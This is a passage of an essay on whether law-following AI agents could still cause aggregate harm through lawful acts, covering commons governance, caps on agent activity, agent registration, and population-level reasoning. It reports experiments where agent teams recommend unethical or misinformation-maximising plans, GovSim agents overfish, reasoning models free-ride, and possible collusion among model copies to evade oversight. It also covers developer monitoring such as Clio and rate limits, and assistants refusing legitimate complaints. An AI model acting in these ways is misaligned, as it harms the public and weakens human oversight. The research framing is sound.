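The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known argument for such controls in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture where anyone may graze cattle. Suppose 100 herders use it, and an extra cow earns its owner $1,000 but does $2,000 of damage to the grass, a loss they all share equally. The owner bears only $20 of the damage, for a net gain of $980. If every herder adds a cow, each earns $1,000 but bears $2,000 of damage, for a net loss of $1,000. Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless, because people who held back would lose out to those who didn't. To prevent ruin, he proposed either private ownership or coercion that most people had agreed to.

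The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that this ruin isn't inevitable. She described communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without selling them or handing them over to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. This was in effect a cap, and it was easy to check because villagers could see how much hay a neighbour had. Hardin's herders had no rules. Ostrom also described communities that failed, and she drew up eight design principles by comparing them with the ones that succeeded.

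The shared resources Ostrom studied each supported between 50 and 15,000 people, many of whom knew each other and expected to stay. A million strangers using AI assistants can't shame one another or meet to revise the rules. Some of her principles could still work for them: clear limits on who may use the resource and how much, reliable monitoring, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.

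Ostrom also found that large systems tend to work when smaller groups within them each manage their own part. A dozen AI developers could form such a group, each responsible for the total its users produce. They deal with each other for years and could check each other's counts. But rival companies that agreed to restrict supply might break competition law, so a public authority would probably have to set the limits. The group would still not include people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

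### What a regulator could count

Requests are the easiest thing to count because the recipient can count them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites limit AI agents' rate of requests instead of blocking them. An anonymous personal agent would get the same kind of free access as an anonymous human visitor, and an agent that proved which subscriber it worked for would get that subscriber's access. Each website would choose its own limits. But limiting each agent doesn't cap the total number of requests, as Wikimedia's speed limit for crawlers showed.

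Computing power is another possible unit. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose that governments give large AI companies free, tradable allowances for the electricity they use to run models for customers. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent surges of complaints. In their model, a company weighs the better performance it gets from more computation against the cost. It ends up using

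(k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

units of computation, where a is the running cost per unit, b is the price of an allowance, and k describes how quickly the gains from extra computation tail off. If k is 1 and a is 0.01, a company uses 10 units without the system. If an allowance then costs 0.03, it uses 5. The allowance price discourages use even when the company got its allowances free, because it can't sell the ones it uses.

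That calculation treats a company's allowances as fixed, but under the proposal they are proportional to its computation, multiplied by a benchmark for how much electricity each operation should take. A company that computes twice as much would eventually get about twice as many allowances, so the system limits waste more than total use. Bornstein and Bedi chose free allowances and this formula partly to keep companies from moving abroad. As models become more efficient, the same electricity can also run more agents.

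Bornstein and Bedi also discuss a "token tax" on the word fragments that AI companies sell. It would hardly affect the benefit office. A forty-page complaint that takes up a clerk's whole morning is about 20,000 tokens, which would cost 30 cents at $15 per million. A 10% tax would add three cents.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority in a queue. One user might spend most of a month's credits on an early slot for an urgent task, while another spreads theirs over many small requests. Ideally, nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Running more agents wouldn't get anyone a larger share, because all of a person's agents would share one budget.

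Tomašev and colleagues note that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly, and that people without an agent would need another way to take part. They also consider letting people exchange the currency for ordinary money, under supervision. If that were easy, rich users could buy more credits, and giving everyone equal credits at the start would make little difference.

### Tying agents to people

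An equal budget for each person works only if nobody can claim more than one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that no current standard stops one operator from creating many agents that look independent. Giving every agent an identifier doesn't solve this. Tomašev and colleagues describe one type that comes directly from a cryptographic key and requires no registration. It is convenient for short-lived agents, but anybody can create a thousand such identifiers. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because one person can use many and a whole office may share one. Japanese officials blocked some submissions to a public consultation by address, according to Schmitz and colleagues.

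One answer is "proof of personhood", which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. BrightID relies on a person's connections to other verified people, while Worldcoin scans the iris. Cryptographic methods can then let people prove they are entitled to something without revealing who they are. But even a perfect iris scan wouldn't stop someone from renting other people's accounts.

Governments could also require every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or organisation that is legally accountable for it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that states have long needed to identify people in order to tax them or let them use the courts. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames for this purpose. AI agents have no comparable system. Even with registration, accountability would be harder to enforce because courts are usually reluctant to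 punish what nobody could foresee, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" has little idea what it will do.

This difficulty matters less for a cap than for a lawsuit, because the regulator only has to count the agent's acts against the principal's allowance, not blame the principal for them. But the other option Hadfield and Koh discuss, making agents legal persons with their own assets, could let a principal dodge a cap by creating more agents, much as a firm could by setting up more companies.

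*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that links each agent to an identified legal person. Software would check an agent's acts against the applicable rules in real time, and the agent's authority could be revoked. The software could presumably also check whether the principal had any allowance left. One limit Blycha and colleagues list is that some participants may stay outside the system. Governments could bring them in by outlawing transactions with unregistered agents, an option Tomašev and colleagues mention. Arbel and colleagues want businesses to check agents' credentials, and the law could enforce this by making businesses that skip the checks share liability for what an agent does. The credentials would normally hide the principal's name from the business, but investigators could find it out.

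### Where a cap on agents could work

A regulator can cap what agents do only if it understands the harm, can count whatever causes it, and has power over everyone who uses the resource. A single court meets these conditions fairly well. Its staff know roughly how much they can handle, and they can count filings and pages and apply the same limit to every filing, wherever the model that wrote it was running.

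A stock exchange is even better placed to enforce limits, because it sees every order and can refuse any of them. European exchanges already have to limit how many orders a firm places for each trade it completes, and circuit breakers can stop trading altogether. The limits on each firm wouldn't prevent a thousand firms from each making one permitted sale at the same moment, so the exchange would still need circuit breakers.

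Trading allowances seems wrong for a court because it matters a great deal who gets a hearing. If people could sell their right to file a claim, some of those who most needed a hearing would sell it. Sulphur dioxide is different because it matters fairly little which power station emits a ton, apart from where the wind takes it. For courts, a page limit is easier to defend, since everyone can still file and a judge can allow more pages in a complicated case.

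A cap on developers is weaker if it applies in only one country. If one country limited how many complaints its developers' assistants could draft, users could switch to a foreign assistant or a downloaded model. Bornstein and Bedi expect AI companies to relocate for similar reasons, and call this "AI leakage". It is therefore usually better to set the limit where the requests arrive. But a free website receives crawlers from all over the world and can't fine any of them. It can only slow down or block the ones it recognises.

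The gradual weakening of institutions that Kulveit and colleagues fear meets none of the three conditions. A government could try to cap AI's share of major corporate decisions at, say, 30%. Companies would then argue about which decisions are major, and about whether AI made a decision when a manager had only approved its recommendation. Competitors abroad would keep automating. Nobody knows whether 30% would be safe, either. Scientists misjudged the Newfoundland cod even though they knew they had to count fish, and for institutions it is less clear what to measure.

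## Whether the objection defeats law-following AI

A catch quota or a page limit costs much less to enforce if people obey it without inspectors. AI agents designed to follow the law would obey such limits without inspectors, which is one reason to build them. The aggregation objection concerns what these agents would do where nobody has set a limit. How much the objection damages the proposal depends partly on what the proposal's supporters claim.

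### What supporters claim

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI agent loyal only to its principal, which they call an "AI henchman", would break the law whenever that served the principal and the risk of getting caught was low. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but a henchman would have neither. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy against a government, because legal immunities protect the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, to be designed to refuse illegal acts and to pass a test of this before deployment.

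O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask law-following AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, and much less about "more niche areas". They accept that an agent might sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal. They are also unsure when the law should require this of private companies' agents.

They also expressly deny claiming that law-following "alone will always prove satisfactory" or that it should be the only constraint on an agent besides its principal's wishes. They add in a footnote that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so. They want a "minimally viable" policy that prevents some of the worst outcomes and gives courts and legislatures time to deal with the rest. They expect that AI agents will require new laws, and the policy would work alongside liability for the people who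 build and use agents.

### The legal alignment programme

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes law-following part of a wider research programme. AI systems could comply with the content of the law, and they could use lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as reasoning from precedent, to apply vague instructions like "respect privacy". Their designers could also copy legal structures, such as the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes. O'Keefe contributed to this paper too, and it makes the same concession: the law is a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, necessary but not sufficient, and legal alignment is no substitute for regulating AI companies.

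OpenAI already instructs its models, in its published specification, to comply with applicable laws. But Kolt points out that the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 doesn't list obeying the law among its "hard constraints".

Kolt and colleagues come close to making the aggregation objection themselves, writing that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale. They think legal alignment could still reduce such risks, for example by stopping agents from fixing prices, but only if the law targets the harmful conduct. They also suggest that laws written for humans could slow agents down enough for people to monitor them. A rule that a person must sign each document might do that, but the benefit office with the million complaints has no such rule.

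In August 2025, more than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues record doubts about whether insurers can price the risks of AI well enough for liability to improve behaviour, how to establish what an agent intended, and whether giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from their developers. The participants also worried about perfect enforcement. People tolerate many rules because authorities enforce them only occasionally. If software checked every website for compliance with European data protection law, rules that are rarely enforced today could become burdensome, perhaps more so than legislators intended. That would be an aggregate effect of obeying the law, but the proceedings don't discuss aggregate harm from acts the law permits.

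### The objection step by step

The aggregation objection can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A law-following agent refuses an act only if the law forbids it.
2. Some large sets of acts would together cause a catastrophe, although the law forbids none of the acts.
3. AI agents could carry out such a set.
4. Therefore, AI agents could cause a catastrophe even if every one of them followed the law.

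The first premise is true almost by definition. The other two are easy to accept if we replace "catastrophe" with "serious harm", since lawful filings have already strained courts. There is much less evidence that they hold for a real catastrophe, and it consists mostly of forecasts, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The conclusion is also only that a catastrophe could happen, not that it is likely.

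The objection shows that following the law isn't enough to make AI safe, which O'Keefe and Kolt and their colleagues already accept. It doesn't show that following the law is worthless as a standard for AI, because a standard that fails to prevent one kind of catastrophe can still help prevent others. An agent that refuses to break into a power grid's computers, or to help an official jail opponents illegally, prevents serious harm even if it also drafts huge numbers of lawful complaints.

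A more careful defender of the strong version could argue that people whose AI won't break the law will turn to lawful means instead. A company whose agent won't hack a competitor might have it file ten thousand objections to the competitor's building permits. This would probably happen sometimes. But lawful means tend to be slower and more visible, which gives the victim and the authorities time to respond. It is hard to think of lawful acts that could harm a hospital as quickly and severely as a cyberattack can.

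So the objection doesn't show that law-following AI is pointless. Lawful acts could still do harm before the law adapted to stop them, but there are four main reasons to think this harm would be smaller than the objection implies.

### Laws that already add up acts

The law already has rules on split deposits, shared nuisances, cumulative effects and total catches, and a law-following agent would obey them. So the second premise is true of fewer sets of acts than it might seem.

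But none of these rules covers the million benefit claimants. An agent may also be unable to apply a rule about totals because it knows only about its own acts.

The proposal's scope is another difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the foundations of criminal, constitutional and tort law, but many rules about totals are in fishery regulations, environmental permits and courts' instructions on document length. A law-following requirement that covered only the foundations would leave agents free to ignore many of the rules on aggregate harm. Regulators could fix this by adding those rules to the requirement. This should take little work, because a limit of ten pages or 200 fish is far easier to interpret than a constitutional right.

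### Negligence and the abuse of rights

Some legal standards are vague enough to apply to conduct that nobody foresaw. Negligence law requires reasonable care in every kind of situation. Many continental European countries also prohibit the abuse of rights. In one French case, a landowner, Coquerel, put up 16-metre wooden frames topped with iron spikes next to a neighbour's airship hangar, and one of the airships tore on them. Coquerel was entitled to build on his own land, but in 1915 France's highest civil court upheld a judgment against him because the spikes served no purpose except to harm his neighbour.

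The same reasoning could apply to a company that buried a competitor in objections. Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting the professional rules that forbid lawyers to make frivolous or abusive claims, so that agents respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. An assistant that did this might write a four-page complaint instead of a forty-page one, because complaint procedures exist to correct wrong decisions, not to take up clerks' time. This would be an improvement, and it wouldn't require a new law.

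It wouldn't stop the surge, because each claimant is using the right to complain for its intended purpose. Even the excessive length of the complaints might come to look reasonable. The workshop proceedings describe research showing that when jurors judge whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution, they give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to how much it costs or how well it works. O'Keefe and colleagues report that language models share this tendency. If every assistant writes forty pages, a forty-page complaint is normal, and neither a jury nor an agent is likely to call it careless.

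Vague standards also take time to become clear. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having an agent predict how a court would rule on an act before performing it. When the pattern is new and each act looks ordinary, the agent will usually predict that its act is lawful, and it will usually be right.

### Amending the law

If lawful acts start to cause serious harm, a legislature can forbid or limit them, and law-following agents will obey the new rule. Kolt and colleagues write that the target of legal alignment updates "automatically" when the law changes. This is the best of the four replies, because an amendment would work better on law-following agents than it does on people.

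Suppose a legislature limits benefit complaints to ten pages from 1 March. People who write their own complaints, or use an assistant that ignores the law, may not hear about the limit for months, and clerks have to send their complaints back. A law-following assistant that looked up the current rules would apply the limit to every complaint it wrote from the first day. If a clerk's time rises in proportion to page count, the extra work caused by a million long complaints would fall from 3.5 million hours a year to about 0.8 million. Legislators could also adjust the limit more often, without waiting for everyone to learn about each change.

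The weakness of this reply is that the law tends to react to a new technology after the damage has started, which Kolt and colleagues acknowledge as the "pacing problem". A few months' delay may be tolerable when the harm is a backlog in the courts, but a selling spiral can be over in minutes, so a rule such as a trading halt has to exist beforehand. The slow weakening of institutions would leave legislators decades to act, but the legislature is one of the institutions that might weaken. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write and enforce the law, which would give them a chance to loosen the rules on agents.

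Instant obedience is also risky. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose reading of a law binds every law-following agent. A mistaken or eccentric ruling that would once have had limited effects could then change the behaviour of millions of agents at once. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. This would make eccentric rulings rarer, but when the panel did issue one, the agents would still all react at once.

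### The record with corporations and states

The law has also dealt with corporations and governments for centuries. Kolt and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, even about superintelligent AI, although Kolt, writing alone, calls the record mixed.

Pollution law supports both views. The American cap on sulphur dioxide worked, but carbon dioxide has kept building up for decades since scientists warned about it. The sulphur dioxide came from power stations under one legislature, whereas carbon dioxide comes from every country and from industries with a strong interest in weak rules. AI agents acting for people all over the world look more like the carbon dioxide case. Kolt adds that after the law recognised corporations, they became powerful enough to shape it to their own ends, and that AI agents with broad legal rights might do the same.

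Legislators may be able to require that AI agents be designed to refuse illegal orders, whereas they can threaten a company's staff with penalties but can't redesign them. O'Keefe and colleagues stress, however, that current training methods don't reliably produce agents that keep to any set of rules. If those methods improve, agents will obey the law better than the history of corporate crime suggests. That won't help with the aggregation objection, because a perfectly law-abiding agent can do everything that a perfectly law-abiding company can.

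### A million accurate letters

Other standards for AI also fail to prevent aggregate harm. An assistant trained to do what users want, regardless of the law, will write a thorough letter of complaint for any claimant who asks. An assistant trained to refuse harmful requests will write it too, because each letter is accurate, helps somebody recover money they are owed, and takes a clerk only a few hours to handle. A kind and honest person with the same skills would gladly write it, so an assistant trained to act like one would as well. Under any of these standards, the assistant writes all million letters and the office still misses its deadlines.

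An assistant could notice the harm if it considered the effects on strangers and knew how busy the office was, but it can't see the queue. If it could, it would have a reason to refuse to help its user, whose claim may be as good as the claims already waiting. Every other instance would have the same reason at the same moment, so they might all refuse and leave the clerks with no claims to process.

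The strong version of the objection therefore proves too much. If the million letters show that legality is a worthless standard, they show the same about obedience and harmlessness, and hardly anyone would conclude that it doesn't matter whether an AI system is harmless. The modest version still holds, but it applies to any standard applied to one action at a time, because the assistant would still consider each letter separately.

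The law may even have a slight advantage over the alternatives. A statute can limit the total and put an official in charge of counting, while an instruction to avoid harm does neither. A developer can change its instructions much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but it has far less authority to decide which claimants should wait.

### Teams of individually aligned agents

Some experimental evidence suggests that a group of AI agents can behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

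They used 12 tasks in which behaving badly could improve the results. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. Each of these tasks was based on a large enforcement action by an American federal agency. In the other two, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The news program could attract more views by recommending false stories, and the hospital program could save money by sending sick patients home.

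A language model graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. Among proposals that attempted the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also rated teams lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

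The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent asked only for financial projections tended not to think about who might get hurt. When one agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored it and left it out of their emails. Reviewers didn't help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent that had itself built a balanced system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Across 90 randomly generated consultancies, differences in team size and structure had only small effects.

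The gap between single agents and teams depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because single agents and teams improved equally. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, in one case because single agents also scored badly. All the models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

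The study bears only indirectly on lawful conduct. The consultancy tasks involve conduct that regulators had alleged was illegal, so a team that recommended it would break the law-following standard rather than expose a gap in it. The agents also worked together on one task, whereas a million claimants' assistants never communicate. The news task is the closest match because recommending a false story is usually legal and the researchers measured the share of false stories among 50 recommendations, although a single program made all 50.

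The results matter more where the law already counts separate acts together. Suppose a managing agent plans four cash deposits of $2,600 to avoid a bank report and gives each to a different instance. Each instance sees one ordinary deposit and has no reason to refuse. A developer that tested the instances separately would find that they all obeyed the law, although the team had committed a crime. Shen and colleagues recommend testing teams as well as individual agents for safety, and tests of whether agents follow the law should also cover both.

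## AI that takes account of what all its instances do

The assistant that wrote a million accurate letters judged each letter separately. A population-level target applies instead to the combined behaviour of all instances of a model, or of all agents in a system. For example, a developer might decide that its assistant should create no more than 100,000 hours of extra work a year for the benefit office. That limit must then be translated into decisions about particular letters. The model could do this while reasoning about a request, the developer or deployer could do it for the model, or several companies could do it together.

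### What if every instance did this?

To universalise an act is to judge it by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant based his ethics on a version of this test. One person who walks across a newly seeded lawn does almost no damage, but if everyone did it, no grass would grow. Some of the same conduct is also wrong under Parfit's principle about sets of acts, but for a different reason.

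The question is hypothetical for a person, because one walker's decision to cross the lawn doesn't make anyone else cross it. It is closer to a question of fact for an AI model, because instances of one model tend to respond alike to similar requests. The reasoning that leads one instance to write forty pages probably leads the others to do so too, so each instance is in effect choosing a response for everyone who sends a similar request.

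The buffer that makes one purchase harmless in Budolfson's argument may not be large enough when a model routinely recommends the product. One extra customer almost certainly won't make Richard print more paper T-shirts. But if a shopping assistant recommended them to 4,000 extra customers and they all bought one, his monthly sales could rise from 15,000 to 19,000, enough to trigger a larger print run.

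A model can therefore choose its response as a policy, by estimating what would happen if everyone likely to send the request got the same response, and picking the response with the best overall result. Unlike Kant's test, this counts only the people likely to ask and allows for differences between them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) recommend this way of thinking in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and which Anthropic uses in training. Because many people with different aims write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They suggest imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message. Claude can tell them which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, because most senders are probably curious or want to stay safe,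 and the answer is easy to find elsewhere. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse its help. The exercise can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

Their example is about mixed intentions, so a million honest claimants would pass easily. To notice the trouble at the benefit office, Claude would also have to ask what happens to the recipient if all the senders get what they want. The exercise allows this question, and Askell and colleagues list the number of people affected among the things that make a harm worse, but Claude would have to think of the question itself.

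They address scale more directly when they discuss opinions. Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to be wary of promoting its views, partly so that people don't all come to think alike. This is a clear case of aggregate harm from lawful acts, since hearing one opinion from a chatbot hurts nobody. It is also an easy case, because Claude can keep its opinions to itself without denying users much.

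Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations. They give this as one reason for Claude to prefer conventional behaviour to dramatic action of its own, for example when it thinks it has discovered fraud. If Claude wrongly suspected fraud in one task out of 10,000 and called the police each time, a million tasks would produce 100 false accusations.

The constitution's absolute prohibitions, by contrast, cover only what Claude does knowingly. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a disaster such as a pandemic without violating any of them. They reserve the prohibitions for flagrant cases and rely on Claude's judgement for the rest.

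OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), mentions scale among its highest principles. OpenAI promises not to allow "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, or uses that erode participation in civic life. It is unclear how this would apply if agents helped people write a million sincere comments for a public consultation, since the comments would overload the officials but would also be participation. OpenAI adds that a model's behaviour can't deal with every risk, so the company also relies on usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents that fill in the details of a task themselves should carefully control their real-world side effects. An agent could do that very well and still add one more comment to those overloading the officials.

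*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* contrasts operational rules with general principles such as Kant's. A developer could use either here. It could train a model to ask what would happen if every instance acted the same way, or it could work out the answer itself and give the model a rule, such as keeping benefit complaints under ten pages. A rule makes the model's behaviour more predictable, and the developer can base it on information that no instance has.

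### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether AI agents can restrain themselves as a group. Their simulation, GovSim, gives five agents running on the same model a shared resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

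The agents can safely take half the fish each month, because the remaining half doubles. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 each. If they take 12 each, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and in the third month they catch the last fish. Each agent then has 32 tons, compared with 120 for a year at 10 a month. Even a selfish agent that could plan ahead would want the group to limit its catch.

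Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept the resource going for the full 12 months, and on average they lasted less than two months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Overuse rose by about a fifth when the agents couldn't talk to each other. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

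They then tried universalisation by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe amount, which many models couldn't work out. When models had to choose a catch without discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from the number rather than from thinking about everyone else.

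A later replication supports this suspicion. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could cooperate with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. It also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and found that the stronger models in mixed groups could lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

But better reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a related game, in which each agent can pay into a shared fund or keep its money and still benefit from what others pay. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often kept their money, while some models without reasoning training contributed reliably. Researchers have since tested institutions for governing agents, including sanctions, reputations and elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During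 Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that govern themselves in a GovSim commons.

The models in the original experiments are more than two years old, and current ones would have no trouble with the arithmetic. The larger problem is that restraint is easier in GovSim than in the benefit office. GovSim has only five agents, and they know how many fish are left, what everyone caught and how fast the stock recovers. An assistant helping one claimant knows none of the corresponding facts.

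### Choosing without seeing the total

Suppose 1,000 drivers ask the same assistant for the quickest way across town, and a side street can take 200 of them before it jams. If each instance rejected any route that would jam if every instance recommended it, none would recommend the side street, and it would stay empty. A better policy is for each instance to recommend the side street at random, with a probability of one in five. This would usually send between about 175 and 225 drivers there, without any contact between the instances. But each instance would need to have both the street's capacity and the number of drivers asking.

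The result of universalising also depends on how an instance describes the act. The office would collapse if everyone with a grievance sent it forty pages, but if everyone it had wrongly refused sent an accurate complaint, it would have to correct its mistakes, which is the purpose of complaints. The same letter fits both descriptions. Critics of Kant have long pointed out that almost any act passes the test if it is described narrowly enough, because little would happen if everyone with a particular name and file number complained.

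Choosing a policy partly solves this, because the relevant group is then everyone whose requests the model would treat alike, which doesn't depend on wording. A developer can estimate the size of that group from its records, but an instance can only guess.

### Fairness to the person who asks

The benefit office can also handle only one in five of its million long complaints. An assistant that applied the side-street policy here would help one claimant in five and turn away the rest. A driver who gets the slower route loses a few minutes and had no special right to the faster one, whereas a claimant has a right to complain and may need the money for rent.

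Refusing would be unfair even without a lottery. The claimant has done the same thing as someone the assistant would have helped a year earlier, when fewer people were asking. People with a lawyer, a rival company's assistant or the skill to write their own letter would still complain, so the refusals would mostly hurt those with no alternative. Askell and colleagues tell Claude never to assume that an unhelpful response is the safe choice, and OpenAI lists maximising users' freedom among its general principles.

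An assistant that refused a request because of the other requests it had received that day would also be following an unpublished rule. Kolt argues that rules AI agents adjust in real time lack the generality and publicity people expect of law, and amount to arbitrary power. He is writing about agents that make law, but an assistant that decided who could reach a court or a welfare office would have much the same power, with even less authority.

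Changing how an assistant helps is much easier to justify than changing whether it helps. It can write four pages if four are enough, and it can avoid sending everything at once. If the office refuses 30,000 people on the same day and gives them 30 days to complain, agents that spread the complaints evenly over that period will send 1,000 a day instead of 30,000 on the first day. Someone whose rent is due should still file first, and users should know about the delay and be able to refuse it. Askell and colleagues object to Claude quietly giving people a watered-down version of what they asked for, and holding a letter back for three weeks without explanation would do that.

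### Restraint and collusion

When fishers agree to catch less, someone who sees only the size of the catch can't tell whether they are protecting the fish stock or trying to raise the price. In GovSim, GPT-4-turbo tended to argue for catches below the sustainable limit. That was only excessive caution, but sellers who persuaded each other to supply less than they could would be a cartel. The Bank of England's idea of giving trading agents objectives that include the public interest carries a similar risk, since agents that can jointly hold back from selling can probably also collude.

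Training a model to think of all its copies as one group might also make it easier for them to cooperate in unsafe behaviour, such as evading human oversight, although nobody has shown that it does. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to join other copies of itself in such behaviour. The risk seems smaller if people set the limit publicly and each instance applies it separately, because the instances then don't need to negotiate.

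### What a developer can detect

Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines partly because the company can see patterns across many conversations that no single conversation reveals. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for finding such patterns. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The software groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group, and discards groups that come from too few people. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search results. The connections between the accounts revealed the violation, even though no single conversation appeared to break the rules.

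A rate limit, which restricts how much one account can do in an hour or a day, is simpler. It would slow down a debt collector whose instances draft ten thousand claims, and a developer could look for evasion by checking whether different accounts share a payment card or send nearly identical instructions. A rate limit would not detect a million people who each ask for one letter. To detect them, the developer has to know what the requests are about.

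Users lose some privacy when a developer counts what all its AI's instances do. People who ask for help with a benefit complaint describe their illnesses, debts and family troubles. A tool like Clio keeps those details out of its results, but software still has to process the original conversations. Once a company can count requests by topic, a government could demand other counts, such as how many people in a city have asked for help organising a protest. Some business customers insist that the developer keep no record of their conversations, so only those customers, as deployers, can count them.

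A developer may make the best use of a count by sharing it with the model. If the developer learned that complaints to one office had tripled and that the office had a backlog, it could add that fact to every instance's instructions, along with the office's page limit and the procedure for urgent cases. Each instance could then write a suitable letter without guessing what the others were doing.

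### Adding up rivals' traffic

No developer can see how many complaints its rivals' assistants write, and companies treat these figures as trade secrets. Developers could still calculate the total without revealing their own counts. Suppose three companies' assistants wrote 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 complaints last year. The first company picks a random number, say 7,421,903, adds its 300,000 and passes the result, 7,721,903, to the second. The second adds 200,000 and passes 7,921,903 to the third, which adds 100,000 and returns 8,021,903 to the first. The first company subtracts its random number and announces the total, 600,000.

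Any two of the companies could still work out the third's figure by sharing information, and the method can't stop a company from lying. A public authority such as the EU's AI Office could collect the figures in confidence and audit them.

### Who is best placed to act

A principal that runs many instances can see the total and reduce it. A managing agent that plans the work can see the total too. Askell and colleagues say that an instance of Claude that directs other instances counts as their operator or user, so those instances will normally give its instructions some benefit of the doubt. The managing instance therefore most needs to check the plan's total effect, since each of the others may see only one small claim. If neither the principal nor the managing agent cares about the total, the developer's rate limits are a second line of defence.

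When many principals use the same model, the developer is in the best position to change how the requests look and when they arrive, because one change affects every user. A legislature or the office itself should decide which users go without, since the developer is poorly placed to do so, and the model can then follow that decision.

When the principals use different models, one developer's restraint achieves little. If twelve assistants each write a twelfth of the complaints and one of them cuts its letters from forty pages to four, total pages fall by only 7.5%. The office can do more by publishing its page limit and current waiting time in a form that any assistant can read. Instances of all twelve models would then have the facts they lack, and no company would have to reveal its traffic. This solution isn't available for gradual disempowerment, because no single office receives the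 decisions that people hand over to AI.
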